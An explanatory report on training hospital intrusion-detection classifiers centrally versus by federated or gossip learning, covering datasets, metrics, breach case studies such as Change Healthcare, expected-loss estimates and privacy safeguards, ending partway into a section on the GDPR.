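# Centralised and distributed training of security classifiers for healthcare data: privacy, points of failure and detection

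## What is a security classifier in a hospital, and where can it be trained?

A security classifier is a machine-learning model that labels events on a computer system, such as network connections or the opening of a patient's record, as normal or as an attack. It learns to do this from past examples. Hospitals run such classifiers inside intrusion detection systems, which monitor a network or computer and raise an alert when they detect a possible attack.

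A single hospital may hold few examples of any one attack, so hospitals have reason to learn from each other's data. They can copy all their records to one server and train a model there, or leave the records where they are and exchange only models. The choice affects patients' privacy, the damage that one failed or hacked machine can do, and how many attacks the classifier detects.

### What the classifiers look for

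*Explainable Machine Learning-Based Security and Privacy Protection Framework* (Si-ahmed, Al-Garadi and Boustia, 2024) separates network-based systems, which monitor traffic, from host-based systems, which monitor activity on one machine. It also distinguishes misuse detection, which compares each event with stored signatures of known attacks, from anomaly detection, in which a model learns normal behaviour and the system flags departures from it.

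Much of the research concerns the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT), which consists of networked medical devices such as monitors, infusion pumps and wearables. In *Intrusion detection system for IoMT in smart hospitals*, Fatima, Kashif and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies and listed the main threats. Attackers can intercept or alter the traffic between a device and its server, flood devices until they stop working, hijack a device to enter the hospital network, or plant ransomware, which encrypts a hospital's data until it pays. Altered readings are a particular danger in medicine. Si-ahmed and colleagues point out that corrupted data can lead to a wrong diagnosis or treatment, and that some devices treat patients automatically, such as insulin systems that set the dose from a glucose reading.

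A classifier that learns from labelled attacks depends on which attacks researchers have staged. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity (CIC) built a 2024 dataset by running 18 attacks against 40 medical devices, 25 real and 15 simulated. The attacks cover flooding from one or many sources, scanning for weak points, abuse of a messaging protocol common among small devices, and spoofing (one machine posing as another), but not ransomware.

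Improper record access is different because the intruder often has a valid password. In *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues (2026) aim to detect staff who open records outside working hours, look up patients of other departments, retrieve records in bulk or otherwise misuse valid credentials. The data come from the audit log, which the record system writes automatically. According to *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care*, each entry gives the viewer, the action, the time and the patient record. Whether an entry is suspicious depends on context. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* treats access as normal when the staff member is responsible for that patient during the shift, and as an anomaly when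 it departs from the hospital's privacy policy.

### Why the training data can be patient data

An audit log names patients by design, so a copy of it is a copy of patient data. Network traffic can also contain protected health information, though this is less obvious. Guidance from HHS, the US health department, defines this as information about a person's health, care or payment for care that identifies the person or could reasonably do so. Its list of identifiers includes IP addresses and device serial numbers as well as names and medical record numbers. An identifier alone is not necessarily protected. In an HHS example, the names and numbers in a phone book are not protected, but the same details are protected if they appear with a sign that the person attended a certain clinic. A traffic log that ties the serial number of a patient's heart monitor to a cardiology server would make the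 same kind of link, even if nobody reads the packets themselves.

Hoang (2026), in *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange*, simulated audit logs for eight providers because organisations rarely share real ones. Iqbal and colleagues generated synthetic logs for much the same reason.

### The dataset WUSTL-EHMS-2020

Each record in a public dataset from Washington University in St. Louis (WUSTL) contains both network traffic data and patient readings. The university's researchers built a laboratory testbed in which sensors on a patient's body feed a gateway, which sends the readings through a switch and a router to a server that displays them. An attacker's laptop intercepts the data on the way. In the attack labelled spoofing, the laptop only reads the packets, which breaches confidentiality. In the other attack, called data injection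 or data alteration, it changes them.

Each record has 35 network measurements, eight patient readings and a label. The readings are temperature, blood oxygen, pulse rate, systolic and diastolic pressure, heart rate, breathing rate and the ST segment, a part of the heart's electrical trace. Of the 16,318 records, 14,272 are normal and 2,046 (12.5%) are attacks. Almohammadi, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *An explainable data-local federated learning framework for intrusion detection*, break the attacks down into 1,124 cases of spoofing and 922 of data alteration.

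Fatima and colleagues count this among the few datasets with real medical content; many studies rely on general network benchmarks instead. However, it comes from one laboratory with a single monitored patient set-up. Its creators labelled a record as an attack when it carried the laptop's MAC address, the hardware number of a network card, and they left that address in the data. Almohammadi and colleagues found that a model given only this column reaches 100% accuracy, because it learns to recognise the attacker's machine and learns nothing about attacks. They removed the column, along with the record number, the source port and others that were constant or revealed the label, and kept 30 inputs. A near-perfect score on this dataset may mean that such columns were left in, so it is worth checking which inputs the modellers used.

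### Four ways to train

In centralised training, every hospital copies its data to one place, where one model learns from all of it. In local-only training, each hospital trains its own model on its own data and shares nothing, so a hospital that has seen few attacks has few examples of them to train on.

Distributed training is a middle option between these two, in which the hospitals train one shared model while each keeps its raw data. In one form, federated learning, a coordinating server collects the hospitals' model updates, combines them and sends back the result. A model update is whatever a site sends instead of its records, usually the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) or the changes to them. In the other form, leaderless training, there is no fixed server, and the sites exchange updates directly or take turns combining them.

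The literature uses "decentralised" for federated learning both with and without a server. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), which introduced federated learning, describes it as decentralised although a server runs it. The European Union's primer, *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), also applies the term to federated learning in general, and calls the variant without a server "completely decentralised". McMahan and colleagues had in mind thousands of phones, each with a little data. A group of hospitals fits the primer's "cross-silo" category, in which a small number of organisations each hold a lot of data.

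### One round of federated averaging

Federated averaging is the standard recipe for combining updates, and it comes from the same 2016 paper. One round with hospitals as the sites goes like this:

1. The coordinating server sends the current model to every hospital, so all of them start from identical parameters.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records. It takes a small batch, works out which way each parameter should move to reduce the errors on that batch, moves it a small step, and carries on through all its records once or several times.
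3. Each hospital sends back its changed parameters. The server also needs to know how many records each hospital trained on.
4. The server averages the returned models, giving each hospital a weight equal to its share of all the records.

The average becomes the starting model of the next round. The fourth step in symbols is

w = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

where w_k is the model from hospital k, n_k is the number of records at that hospital, n is the total over all hospitals, and Σ means "add up over the hospitals".

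Suppose three hospitals hold 8,000, 1,000 and 1,000 records. Take a single parameter, say the coefficient that sets how strongly irregular packet timing counts as a sign of attack. After local training the large hospital has it at 0.2 and the two small ones at 0.9 and 1.0. The weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the server computes

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.35.

The shared model's value is 0.35, whereas a plain average would be 0.7. The shared value is close to the large hospital's, although the other two hospitals found irregular timing a much stronger signal. The server combines every parameter in the same way, and all three hospitals begin the next round from the shared model.

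Weighting by size approximates training on the pooled data. The average error over all 10,000 records equals the average of the hospitals' own errors, weighted by their record counts. If each hospital takes one step using all its records, the weighted average of the three models is exactly the model that one step on the pooled data would have produced. Federated averaging gives up this exact match to reduce communication. With batches of 100 and one pass through the data, the large hospital takes 80 steps per round and each small one takes 10, so the models have drifted apart by the time they are averaged.

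Averaging models that have drifted apart can fail, as McMahan and colleagues showed with two digit-recognition models trained on separate samples of 600 images. The average was bad when the two models started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same ones, it had a lower error on the full training set than either model alone. This is why each round begins by sending every participant the same model.

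To average their models, the hospitals must give them the same inputs, since a coefficient for packet timing can only be averaged with another coefficient for packet timing. The models must also consist of numbers that can be meaningfully averaged, which rules out some of the most common classifiers, those that combine many decision trees. For those, Almohammadi and colleagues had each site upload its trained trees once. The server keeps every site's model and takes a weighted average of the models' scores for each new event.

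### Training without a server

Ozturk, Atli and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification*, give a clear account of direct exchange, known as gossip learning. Their models read tissue images, but the method carries over. Each site trains locally, swaps models with its neighbours in a network fixed in advance, and mixes:

new w_i = (1 − β) · w_i + β · (plain average of the neighbours' models)

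Here w_i is the model at site i after local training, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the neighbours' models is mixed into it. With β at 0.5 and every hospital linked to both others, the large hospital's model moves from 0.2 to 0.575, and the small hospitals' models move from 0.9 to 0.75 and from 1.0 to 0.775. This produces three similar models, whereas federated averaging produced one. The three average 0.7 because the formula gives every neighbour the same weight, whatever its size.

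The turn-taking variety is best known for its use in hospitals. In *Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning*, Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues (2021) objected that federated learning leaves the parameters with a central custodian, "which concentrates power". In their design, the members elect one of themselves to merge the models. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* explains that the elected member changes during training. A blockchain, here a shared ledger open only to admitted members, manages admissions and elections. The researchers tested the design on diagnosing diseases such as leukaemia and tuberculosis, not on detecting attacks.

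### Storing, training and running are separate choices

Discussions of "centralised" security often fail to distinguish between where the data are stored, where the model is trained, and where the trained model runs, examining live events and raising alarms. This is because in the conventional design, as Almohammadi and colleagues describe it, all parties send their traffic logs to a central server that both trains and runs the detector. The four arrangements, however, specify only where the training data are stored and where the model is trained.

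| Arrangement | Training records | Training | What leaves a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Copies on one server | On that server | Records |
| Local-only | At each hospital | At each hospital | Nothing |
| Federated | At each hospital | At each hospital; a server combines | Model updates, to the server |
| Leaderless | At each hospital | At each hospital; the members combine | Model updates, to other members |

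The *White paper on cybersecurity in the healthcare sector. The HEIR solution* (2023) describes a hospital trial of HEIR, a security system for hospitals. HEIR's technical team trained a model on about 2.5 million anonymised log records, covering 20 months, from the hospital's main systems. It then linked the trained model to the hospital's live logs, where unexpected behaviour triggers an alert. In *Federated Intrusion Detection for IoT with Heterogeneous Cohort Privacy* (2021), the detector instead runs in a gateway beside the user's devices, and a security company in the cloud combines updates from many gateways into one model.

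A centrally trained classifier can run as a copy in every hospital, and those copies keep flagging attacks if the training server breaks down. In theory, hospitals could also train a model with federated learning and then stream all their live traffic to one cloud service that runs it, but the raw data would then leave the hospitals.

### How to score a classifier

Most classifiers give each event a score between 0 and 1, and the system raises an alarm when the score reaches the decision threshold, often 0.5. This threshold divides events into four groups: attacks flagged (true positives, TP), attacks missed (false negatives, FN), normal events flagged (false positives, FP) and normal events passed (true negatives, TN).

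Accuracy, the share of events labelled correctly, is a poor measure when attacks are rare. A model that labels every record in WUSTL-EHMS-2020 as normal is right about all 14,272 normal records and misses all 2,046 attacks, yet its accuracy is 14,272 / 16,318, or 87.5%.

Recall is the share of real attacks that the classifier flags, TP / (TP + FN), so the always-normal model has a recall of 0. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, TP / (TP + FP). Raising one usually lowers the other. In Hoang's simulation of 500 record-access sessions, 99 of them improper, simple rules caught all 99 with a precision of about 0.85, which means about 17 false alarms. A machine-learning method raised fewer alerts but missed some improper sessions.

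A hypothetical classifier that flags 1,000 of the 2,046 attacks in WUSTL-EHMS-2020 and raises 100 false alarms would have an accuracy of 93%, only five and a half points better than the always-normal model. Its precision would be 0.91, but its recall would be 0.49, so it would miss more than half the attacks.

Precision also depends on how common attacks are, and 12.5% is a high share. On a network where one event in 1,000 is an attack, the same classifier would flag about 490 of the 1,000 attacks in a million events and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so its precision would drop from 0.91 to below 0.07. Staff who face that many false alarms for each real attack flagged soon stop reading the alerts, which Fatima and colleagues list among the main limits of these systems.

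The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) puts all four groups into one number:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1 (every label wrong) through 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (every label right), and it stays informative when attacks are rare. The invented classifier scores 0.64. For the model that labels everything normal, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0.

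AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen normal event, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A classifier can have a good AUC and still raise no useful alarms at a given threshold. Almohammadi and colleagues trained a model on only the record number, which carries some information because the testbed's attacks came in bursts. Its AUC was 0.77, but at a threshold of 0.5 all its alarms were false, and its figures matched those of a model that labels every event normal: accuracy 87.5%, recall 0 and MCC 0. A lower threshold would have caught some attacks but also raised more false alarms.

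## What does pooling patient data on one server put at risk?

Papers that propose distributed training tend to open by arguing against the central server. Si-ahmed and colleagues argue that pooling may violate patients' privacy, and call the central node a "single point of failure" because an attacker who compromises it could endanger the whole system. In *SA-FLIDS*, a design for a federated intrusion detection system in hospitals, Bensaid (2024) uses similar words, but about storing large amounts of medical data in the cloud, and also objects to one entity managing everyone's data.

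The phrase covers three different claims:

- If the central server goes down, detection stops at every hospital (availability).
- If an attacker takes control of the server, they can corrupt every hospital's classifier (integrity).
- If an attacker copies the data on the server, they expose the patients of every hospital at once (confidentiality).

In engineering, a single point of failure is a component whose loss stops the whole system. The term does not fit the theft of patient records, because a server keeps working after someone copies its files. For confidentiality, the server is better described as a single high-value target. A spare server protects against an outage but not against theft, and if it holds another copy of the records, it gives thieves a second target. Whether the term fits the risk to availability depends on where the trained classifier runs.

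### What stops when the central server fails

Suppose ten hospitals stream their network traffic to one server that both trains and runs the classifier. If the server goes down, no hospital gets alarms from the classifier, though tools on each hospital's own network, such as a firewall that matches known attack signatures, keep working. Engineers can set the connection to fail open, so that traffic continues unchecked, or to fail closed, so that the network blocks any traffic the classifier has not checked. Failing open is probably less harmful in a hospital, because failing closed could cut a bedside monitor off from the nurses' station. Hospitals that keep their own traffic logs can send them for scoring once the server is back, and may then find an intruder, though late.

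In this arrangement, the server is a single point of failure, so an attacker who can knock it offline can choose when all ten hospitals lose their alarms.

If the server is used only for training, the copies of the model in the hospitals keep raising alarms during an outage, but nobody can retrain the model on new kinds of attack or the traffic of newly bought devices. A one-day outage does almost no harm. After several months, the model may miss newer attacks and raise false alarms about equipment that was not in its training data. Any hospital can supply a copy of the model for the rebuilt server, but the training records are lost if the server held the only copy.

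Running the classifier centrally creates a single point of failure for detection, but centralised training alone does not. Si-ahmed and colleagues mean a design that does both, since they describe a central node that receives and processes all the data. Even in that design, a standby server can remove the weakness, and it needs only the trained model, not the patients' records.

Moving the classifier into the hospitals reduces the scale of an outage but does not rule one out. Bensaid's detector runs on machines close to the devices in each hospital or clinic, and Bensaid warns that losing the local server would disrupt services such as vital-sign monitoring.

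### The Change Healthcare outage

The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare is an example of a hub failing, though it was a service hub rather than a server for training classifiers. Change, a subsidiary of the US company UnitedHealth Group, passes claims, prescriptions and payments between doctors, pharmacies and insurers. According to the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness*, it handles 15 billion transactions a year, touching one in three patient records.

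Witty (2024), UnitedHealth's chief executive, told Congress in *Testimony of Andrew Witty* that criminals used compromised credentials on 12 February to enter a remote-access portal that did not have multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity). They moved through the systems, copied data, and on 21 February released ransomware that encrypted Change's systems. The company did not yet know how they had got in, so it immediately cut the connections to Change's data centres. Witty said that this was extremely disruptive but right, and that the attack never spread beyond Change.

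Part of the outage was therefore a deliberate response to the break-in. Operators who suspected an intruder on a central detection server would face the same choice, so a breach of such a server can easily become an outage.

Recovery took between two weeks and nine months, depending on the service. By 7 March, 99% of the pharmacies that had used Change could process claims again. On 1 May, Witty reported that medical claims across the health system were near normal levels, partly because providers had switched to other channels, and that Change's own payment processing was at about 86% of its earlier level. Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare restores claims clearinghouse* reports that the clearinghouse, which routes claims from providers to insurers, came back only in November. The company was still restoring other platforms at that point, according to KFF Health News' *Change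 Healthcare's Claims Center Is Back Online Months After Cyberattack* (2024). The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) dates the return of most systems to late April 2024, but a June 2026 update to its *Change Healthcare cyberattack and outage* (2024) still describes financial, administrative and legal effects on doctors' practices.

In March 2024 the AHA surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals about the attack on Change Healthcare. It found that 74% had seen a direct effect on patient care, such as delays in authorising treatment, and 94% a financial effect. A third said the attack had disrupted more than half their revenue. UnitedHealth lent providers $8.5 billion. In the same survey, 67% of hospitals called it difficult or very difficult to change clearinghouse, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *94% of hospitals take financial hit from Change hack*. Change was a single point of failure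 because its loss stopped a function that most of its customers could not quickly get elsewhere.

The Change Healthcare outage is only loosely comparable to the loss of a central detector. Claims stopped on the first morning, whereas losing a detector does harm only if an attack comes while it is down. The ransomware at Change came nine days after the break-in. If a detector were down for a few hours in such a period, staff could still catch the intruder afterwards, but an outage of several weeks would cover the whole attack. Hospitals that hold a copy of the model can also run it themselves, which they could not do with a national clearinghouse.

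### What an attacker can do with control of the server

An attacker who controls the central server could corrupt the classifier without shutting the server down, by changing labels in the training data, editing the finished model, or raising the decision threshold. Every hospital would then receive the same faulty model from the server, so running a copy locally would not protect against this attack.

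Tampering with the labels on a central server could be hard to notice. Suppose an attacker relabels the 922 data alteration cases in WUSTL-EHMS-2020 as normal, and the model learns the new labels perfectly. It flags all 1,124 spoofing cases but misses every altered reading, so its true recall is 1,124 / 2,046, or 55%. If the engineers test it on records from the same server, the test labels are wrong in the same way and the measured recall is 100%. The missed attacks could lead a doctor to the wrong treatment. A hospital could discover the problem by keeping some labelled attacks of its own and testing each new model on them before installing it.

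Engineers would call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several parts that were supposed to be independent. It is closer to a single point of failure than theft is, because one compromised machine can end the detection of a chosen attack everywhere. In one respect it is more dangerous than an outage, because the system keeps running. Staff would notice a dead server quickly, but a model that passes altered readings could stay in use for months.

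The Change attack does not support this claim, because Witty described theft and encryption, not quiet changes to data or models. The claim rests on how the design works and on laboratory experiments with corrupted training data.

### What thieves have taken from hubs and from hospitals

Real events support the confidentiality claim much more strongly. The official count of people affected by the Change breach rose from roughly 100 million in late 2024 to 190 million in January 2025. The final figure is about 192.7 million. The company gave it in a letter to New Hampshire's attorney general, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare data breach toll reaches 192.7 million*, and it also appeared on the US health department's website. NTD's *Hack at UnitedHealth's Tech Unit Impacted 192.7 Million People* calls it the largest healthcare data breach in the United States. When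 Witty testified, the company had found no sign that the thieves had taken doctors' charts or full medical histories. The breach was so large because Change sat between so many providers and insurers.

The breach at Aesto is a closer parallel to a pooled training set. Aesto is an Alabama company that moves and archives records for medical facilities when they change software. Hackers were in its cloud storage from 2 to 18 December 2025. Greig (2026) reported in *Health data of more than 9.5 million people leaked from Aesto* that they took data on more than 9.5 million people from at least 30 healthcare organisations. The data included names, Social Security numbers, medical information and insurance details.

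Aesto's lawyer stated that the incident did not affect the healthcare organisations' own systems. A hospital with perfect defences would still have lost these records, because it had given a copy to Aesto. The hospitals also depended on Aesto to learn what had happened. According to *Aesto LLC Security Incident* (Pollock, 2026), the company detected the intrusion on 18 December, confirmed on 26 May that patient information might have leaked, notified the affected organisations on 26 June, and gave federal regulators the total only around the start of September.

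Records kept on a healthcare provider's own systems can also be stolen. NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public healthcare system in the United States, reported in its *Notice of Data Breach* that an intruder was in its systems from about 25 November 2025 to 11 February 2026 and copied files, apparently after a security breach at an outside vendor. At least 1.8 million people are confirmed to have been affected. The Next Web's *Hackers stole fingerprints and medical data from 1.8 million people* adds that the stolen data included fingerprints, which, unlike passwords, people cannot change.

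In July 2026 the attackers, an extortion group called LeakNet, claimed a much larger figure, saying they held 11 terabytes of data on more than 12 million people. Neither the health system nor regulators nor an independent forensic review had confirmed this when SC Media's *Data extortion group claims 12 million patient records stolen* (2026) appeared. The system treats over one million patients a year, according to a letter from the US Senate's health committee (Senate HELP Committee, 2026). At that rate, it would take roughly a decade to treat 12 million people even if no patient ever returned. The claim could still be true because hospitals keep old records, but the annual patient numbers are a reason to keep using the confirmed figure.

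None of these organisations was training a security classifier on the stolen data. Change was a service hub, Aesto kept an archive, and NYC Health + Hospitals is a care provider with its own records. Their cases show that thieves break into hubs, that one theft can affect the patients of dozens of organisations, and that an extra copy can leak while the originals stay secure. They do not show how often this happens, because hubs that nobody broke into are not reported. A training set for a security classifier could leave out the Social Security numbers and insurance details that identity thieves want, so the theft of the same number of records might do less harm.

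The New York case also shows a limit of distributed storage. Keeping records at each hospital confines a theft to one hospital only if the hospitals have no shared point of access. If ten hospitals give the same vendor access to their networks, one breach at the vendor could expose all ten.

### An expected-loss calculation

Whether pooling raises the expected number of stolen records depends mainly on whether the pool is an extra copy or the only copy. In an invented example, ten hospitals have one million patients each, every store of records has a 2% chance of a breach each year, and a breach exposes everything in the store. The expected yearly loss is the chance of a breach times the number of records, added up over all stores.

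If the records stay at the hospitals, the expected loss is

10 × 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 200,000 records a year.

If the hospitals keep their records and also copy them to a pool with the same 2% chance of a breach, the pool adds

0.02 × 10,000,000 = 200,000,

which doubles the total to 400,000. It also creates a 2% chance of losing all ten million records in one breach, which could not happen before. The table adds a pool with better defences, whose yearly chance of a breach is 0.5%, and the case in which the hospitals delete their own copies.

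| Where the records are | Expected records stolen a year | Chance of at least one breach | Chance that one breach exposes all ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals only | 200,000 | 18.3% | 0 |
| Hospitals and a pool at 2% | 400,000 | 19.9% | 2% |
| Hospitals and a pool at 0.5% | 250,000 | 18.7% | 0.5% |
| Pool only, at 2% | 200,000 | 2% | 2% |
| Pool only, at 0.5% | 50,000 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

An extra copy of the data adds to the expected loss, however good its defences. The chance of at least one breach during the year rises only slightly, from 18.3% to 19.9% with the weaker pool, but the worst breach becomes ten times as large. The chance that someone steals a given patient's record at least once in the year rises from 2% to just under 4%.

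If a single pool replaces the hospitals' separate stores and is defended only as well as they were, the expected loss stays the same. With the pool, nobody loses anything in most years, but about once in fifty years thieves take every record. A patient who cares only about their own record has no reason to prefer either arrangement. A health department that would have to deal with ten million victims at once might well prefer the small, frequent breaches of separate stores. If the pool's annual breach chance is 0.5% instead of 2%, its expected loss falls to a quarter, and breaches of any size become much rarer than with separate stores.

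Hospitals that pool patient records will not give up their own copies, because doctors need them for treatment. A pool could more realistically replace local copies of the data that security classifiers learn from. A hospital could send its audit logs and traffic captures to the pool and delete its own copies, but its staff would then depend on the pool to investigate incidents.

The calculation also leaves out any break-ins the shared classifier stops, which would lower the hospitals' own breach rate. With an extra copy in the pool, the total drops below the original 200,000 only if the hospitals' breach chance and the pool's add up to less than 2%. If the pool's chance is 0.5%, the hospitals' must fall from 2% to below 1.5%, so the classifier would have to prevent more than a quarter of their breaches. If the pool's chance is 2%, even a classifier that prevented every breach at the hospitals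 would only bring the total back to 200,000. If distributed training produces an equally good classifier, the hospitals get the same reduction without the pool.

The figures in the table are calculated as if breaches were independent, which favours keeping records at separate hospitals. A shared vendor would make it more likely that several hospitals lose their records together. This would change the spread of the losses but not the expected number, as long as each hospital's own chance of a breach stays at 2%. The figures also leave out any extra attacks that a pool of ten million records might attract compared with a hospital with one million, which favours the pool. If thieves attacked the pool five times as often, each attack would need about one-fifth the chance of success of an attack on a single hospital for the pool to match the hospital's 2%, and about one-twentieth for it to reach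 0.5%.

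## Can patient data be pooled safely and lawfully?

A defender of centralised training would build a store that holds only the fields a classifier needs, under codes instead of names, for a few months at a time. Most objections to pooling are instead about a server that holds full copies of patient records. A specialist team would patch the store's machines and monitor them around the clock. A small hospital that cannot afford such a team may well keep its own logs less safely than the pool would.

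The defence depends on how well the safeguards work together, because each deals with some dangers and leaves others open.

### Collecting fewer fields

Data that hospitals leave out of the pool cannot be stolen from it. Leaving fields out may weaken detection, however, so the hospitals need to know which fields the classifier uses. Almohammadi and colleagues tested this on WUSTL-EHMS-2020, whose records combine network measurements with eight patient readings. They trained a gradient-boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees, centrally on 70% of the records and tested it on the other 30%. They repeated this with five random splits and left out the columns that identify the attacker's machine.

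| Inputs | Number of inputs | Recall | MCC | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All legitimate inputs | 30 | 0.529 | 0.702 | 0.924 |
| Network measurements only | 22 | 0.513 | 0.691 | 0.888 |
| Patient readings only | 8 | 0.122 | 0.313 | 0.770 |

Each test set contains about 614 attacks. The model with all inputs detects about 325 of them, the model without patient readings about 315, and the model with only the readings about 75.

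Without the readings, the model therefore misses about ten more attacks. The drop in MCC, 0.011, is hardly larger than the variation between random splits (a standard deviation of 0.009 for the full model), so it may be noise. The drop in AUC, 0.036, is about five times its standard deviation, so the readings do help the model rank events. A hospital that lowered its decision threshold to catch more attacks might lose more by leaving out the readings than the drop in MCC indicates.

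On this evidence, data pooled for detecting network attacks could leave out its most sensitive columns with little loss of detection performance. But the evidence comes from a single testbed, and there are specific reasons to doubt that it applies elsewhere.

The attacker's laptop sat between the sensors and the server, and altering a packet in transit probably disturbs its timing, which network measurements detect. An attacker who had taken over the monitor itself could send false readings with normal timing, so only the readings could reveal the attack. The dataset contains no attacks of that kind, and the readings alone were poor at detecting even the alterations it does contain. About 280 of the 614 test attacks are alterations, so a model that catches 75 attacks using only the readings finds at most a little over a quarter of the alterations.

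Part of the readings' apparent value may also come from timing. The attacks came in bursts, and a patient's temperature drifts slowly, so a reading can hint at when the testbed produced a record. Almohammadi and colleagues checked for such effects by keeping blocks of 500 successive records together, so that records close in time were rarely split between the training and test data. The MCC stayed at 0.700, but the AUC fell from 0.924 to 0.870. They ran this check only with all inputs, so it is unclear how much the readings would add without the timing information.

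All of this concerns network traffic. In an audit log, the classifier examines the link between a member of staff and a patient, so the hospital can't simply delete the patient column. It could instead work out the useful facts itself, such as whether the viewer was responsible for that patient during the shift, and send those without the patient's number. But the hospital must then decide in advance which facts matter. If a new kind of snooping appears, the pooled data will lack the field needed to detect it.

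### Do network logs identify patients without the readings?

Whether hospitals can pool their logs safely and lawfully depends on what the logs record. A full packet capture stores the contents of messages, which can include names and readings if the devices do not encrypt them. A flow record stores only the addresses at each end of a connection, the time, and the number and sizes of the packets.

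Device addresses and serial numbers can identify a patient when matched against the hospital's list of which device went to whom. The risk varies greatly by device. A bedside monitor may serve a hundred patients a year, so its address identifies a bed, and a thief would also need the date to find the person. An insulin pump may belong to one patient for years, so every line of data about it is also about that patient.

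The network inputs in the feature test excluded addresses, ports and record numbers, which removes most of what identifies people. The remaining inputs are mainly packet sizes, gaps between packets, data rates and losses. A single row of them would be very hard to trace to anyone.

A long series of rows reveals more than a short one. Devices differ in the size and timing of their messages, so traffic can reveal the type of device, which can in turn reveal a diagnosis. If a small clinic has one patient with a particular heart monitor, anyone who knows that the patient was monitored from 3 to 17 March can link the monitor's traffic to them. Hospitals can reduce this risk by rounding times or removing the clinic's name, but a classifier that looks for activity at unusual hours needs at least the hour.

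Staff still need the addresses to find the device when an alarm goes off, but the addresses can stay at the hospital. Only the measurements need to be pooled for training, and a hospital that runs its own copy of the finished model can use its local log to match each alarm to a device.

### Pseudonymisation

Pseudonymisation replaces names and patient numbers with codes and keeps the means of reversing this somewhere else. One way to make the codes is with a hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled string that nobody can directly unscramble. But if the hospitals simply hash a ten-digit patient number, a thief can hash all ten billion possible numbers and look for matches, which takes a modern graphics card seconds. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this attack unless the thief also steals the key, so the key should never be on the pool's servers.

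Replacing patients' identities with well-designed codes still leaves the pattern of events visible. Suppose a newspaper reports that a politician arrived at a certain emergency department on a Saturday night. A thief who has the pooled audit log finds a dozen codes whose records the emergency staff opened that night. A second report, about a follow-up visit, narrows the dozen to one. The thief can then see every department that has opened that record since, perhaps including the cancer ward.

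Changing the pseudonymous codes every month, or giving each hospital its own key, reduces the number of records that can be linked to one person. It also hides patterns the classifier should detect, such as an employee who looks up the same former partner month after month, or an intruder who searches for one person at several hospitals.

### Short retention

If the pool deletes its logs after a month, a thief who copies it once gets one month of events instead of several years' worth. The number of patients exposed falls proportionally less, because people with chronic illnesses appear in every month's logs.

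Retention limits do little against an intruder who keeps access for months, because the intruder can copy each month's logs before they are deleted. The intruder at NYC Health + Hospitals had access for about eleven weeks. Thirty-day retention would also have hindered the investigators there, because logs from the day of the break-in would have been deleted before the intruder's access ended.

Training suffers as well, since rare attacks may not appear in a given month. The HEIR trial used 20 months of logs. A sensible compromise would be to keep the few confirmed attacks for longer and delete most of the normal traffic, which makes up most of the data and concerns far more patients.

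### Secure processing environments

In a secure processing environment, analysts log in to a controlled system, work on the data there, and can take out only results that the operator has approved. This protects well against careless copying and theft by analysts, but less well against the operator's own administrators or an intruder who gains their access rights.

A security classifier poses a special problem because the trained model itself must leave the environment, and some models contain their training data. K-nearest neighbours, one of the seven types that Almohammadi and colleagues compared, labels a new event by finding the most similar training records, so exporting the model normally means exporting those records. Other models contain much less, but they can still leak some information about their training data, as can the model updates in distributed training. An operator would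 need rules about which types of model may leave and would have to test each model before release.

### Encryption and isolated hardware

Encryption makes the data on a stolen disk or in an intercepted transfer unreadable without the key. It does not help much against an intruder who logs in with a valid account, as the criminals at Change Healthcare did, because the system decrypts the data for anyone using that account. Ordinary training also needs readable data, so the server must decrypt the logs during training.

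Some processors narrow this gap by running a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's administrator cannot read. The processor sends the hospital a signed statement of which program is running inside, a step called attestation. The hospital sends its key only after checking that the program is the agreed training code.

Attestation shows which code is running, but not whether that code has flaws. In the Foreshadow attack, published in 2018, researchers also read protected memory on Intel processors by exploiting the way the processors execute instructions before confirming that those instructions should run. Protected memory doesn't keep the service available either, since the operator can still switch the machine off.

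### Standby servers

Replication protects against outages. If two servers are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, both are down together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year, compared with more than three and a half days for a single server. This is the reason for failover, in which the second server takes over automatically when the first one stops.

In practice, both servers often fail together. If a tenth of each server's downtime comes from causes that hit both, such as a faulty update, a stolen administrator password or ransomware that spreads between them, the expected time with both down rises to more than nine hours a year. If an attacker deletes records or changes labels on the first server, a live replica makes the same changes. Protecting against this requires older copies that the running system cannot overwrite, but these keep data that a short retention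 period should have removed.

With all the safeguards in place, the main remaining danger to patients is an intruder with administrator rights. Breaking into a single hospital would give such an intruder one hospital's logs with names, while breaking into the pool would give ten hospitals' logs without names, readings or addresses. It is not obvious which breach would be worse, though for network measurements a breach of the pool may well do less harm. The case for the pool is weaker for audit logs, because patterns of access can point to individuals.

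### What the GDPR asks

The three laws considered here allow hospitals to pool security logs if they meet certain conditions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets the most demanding ones.

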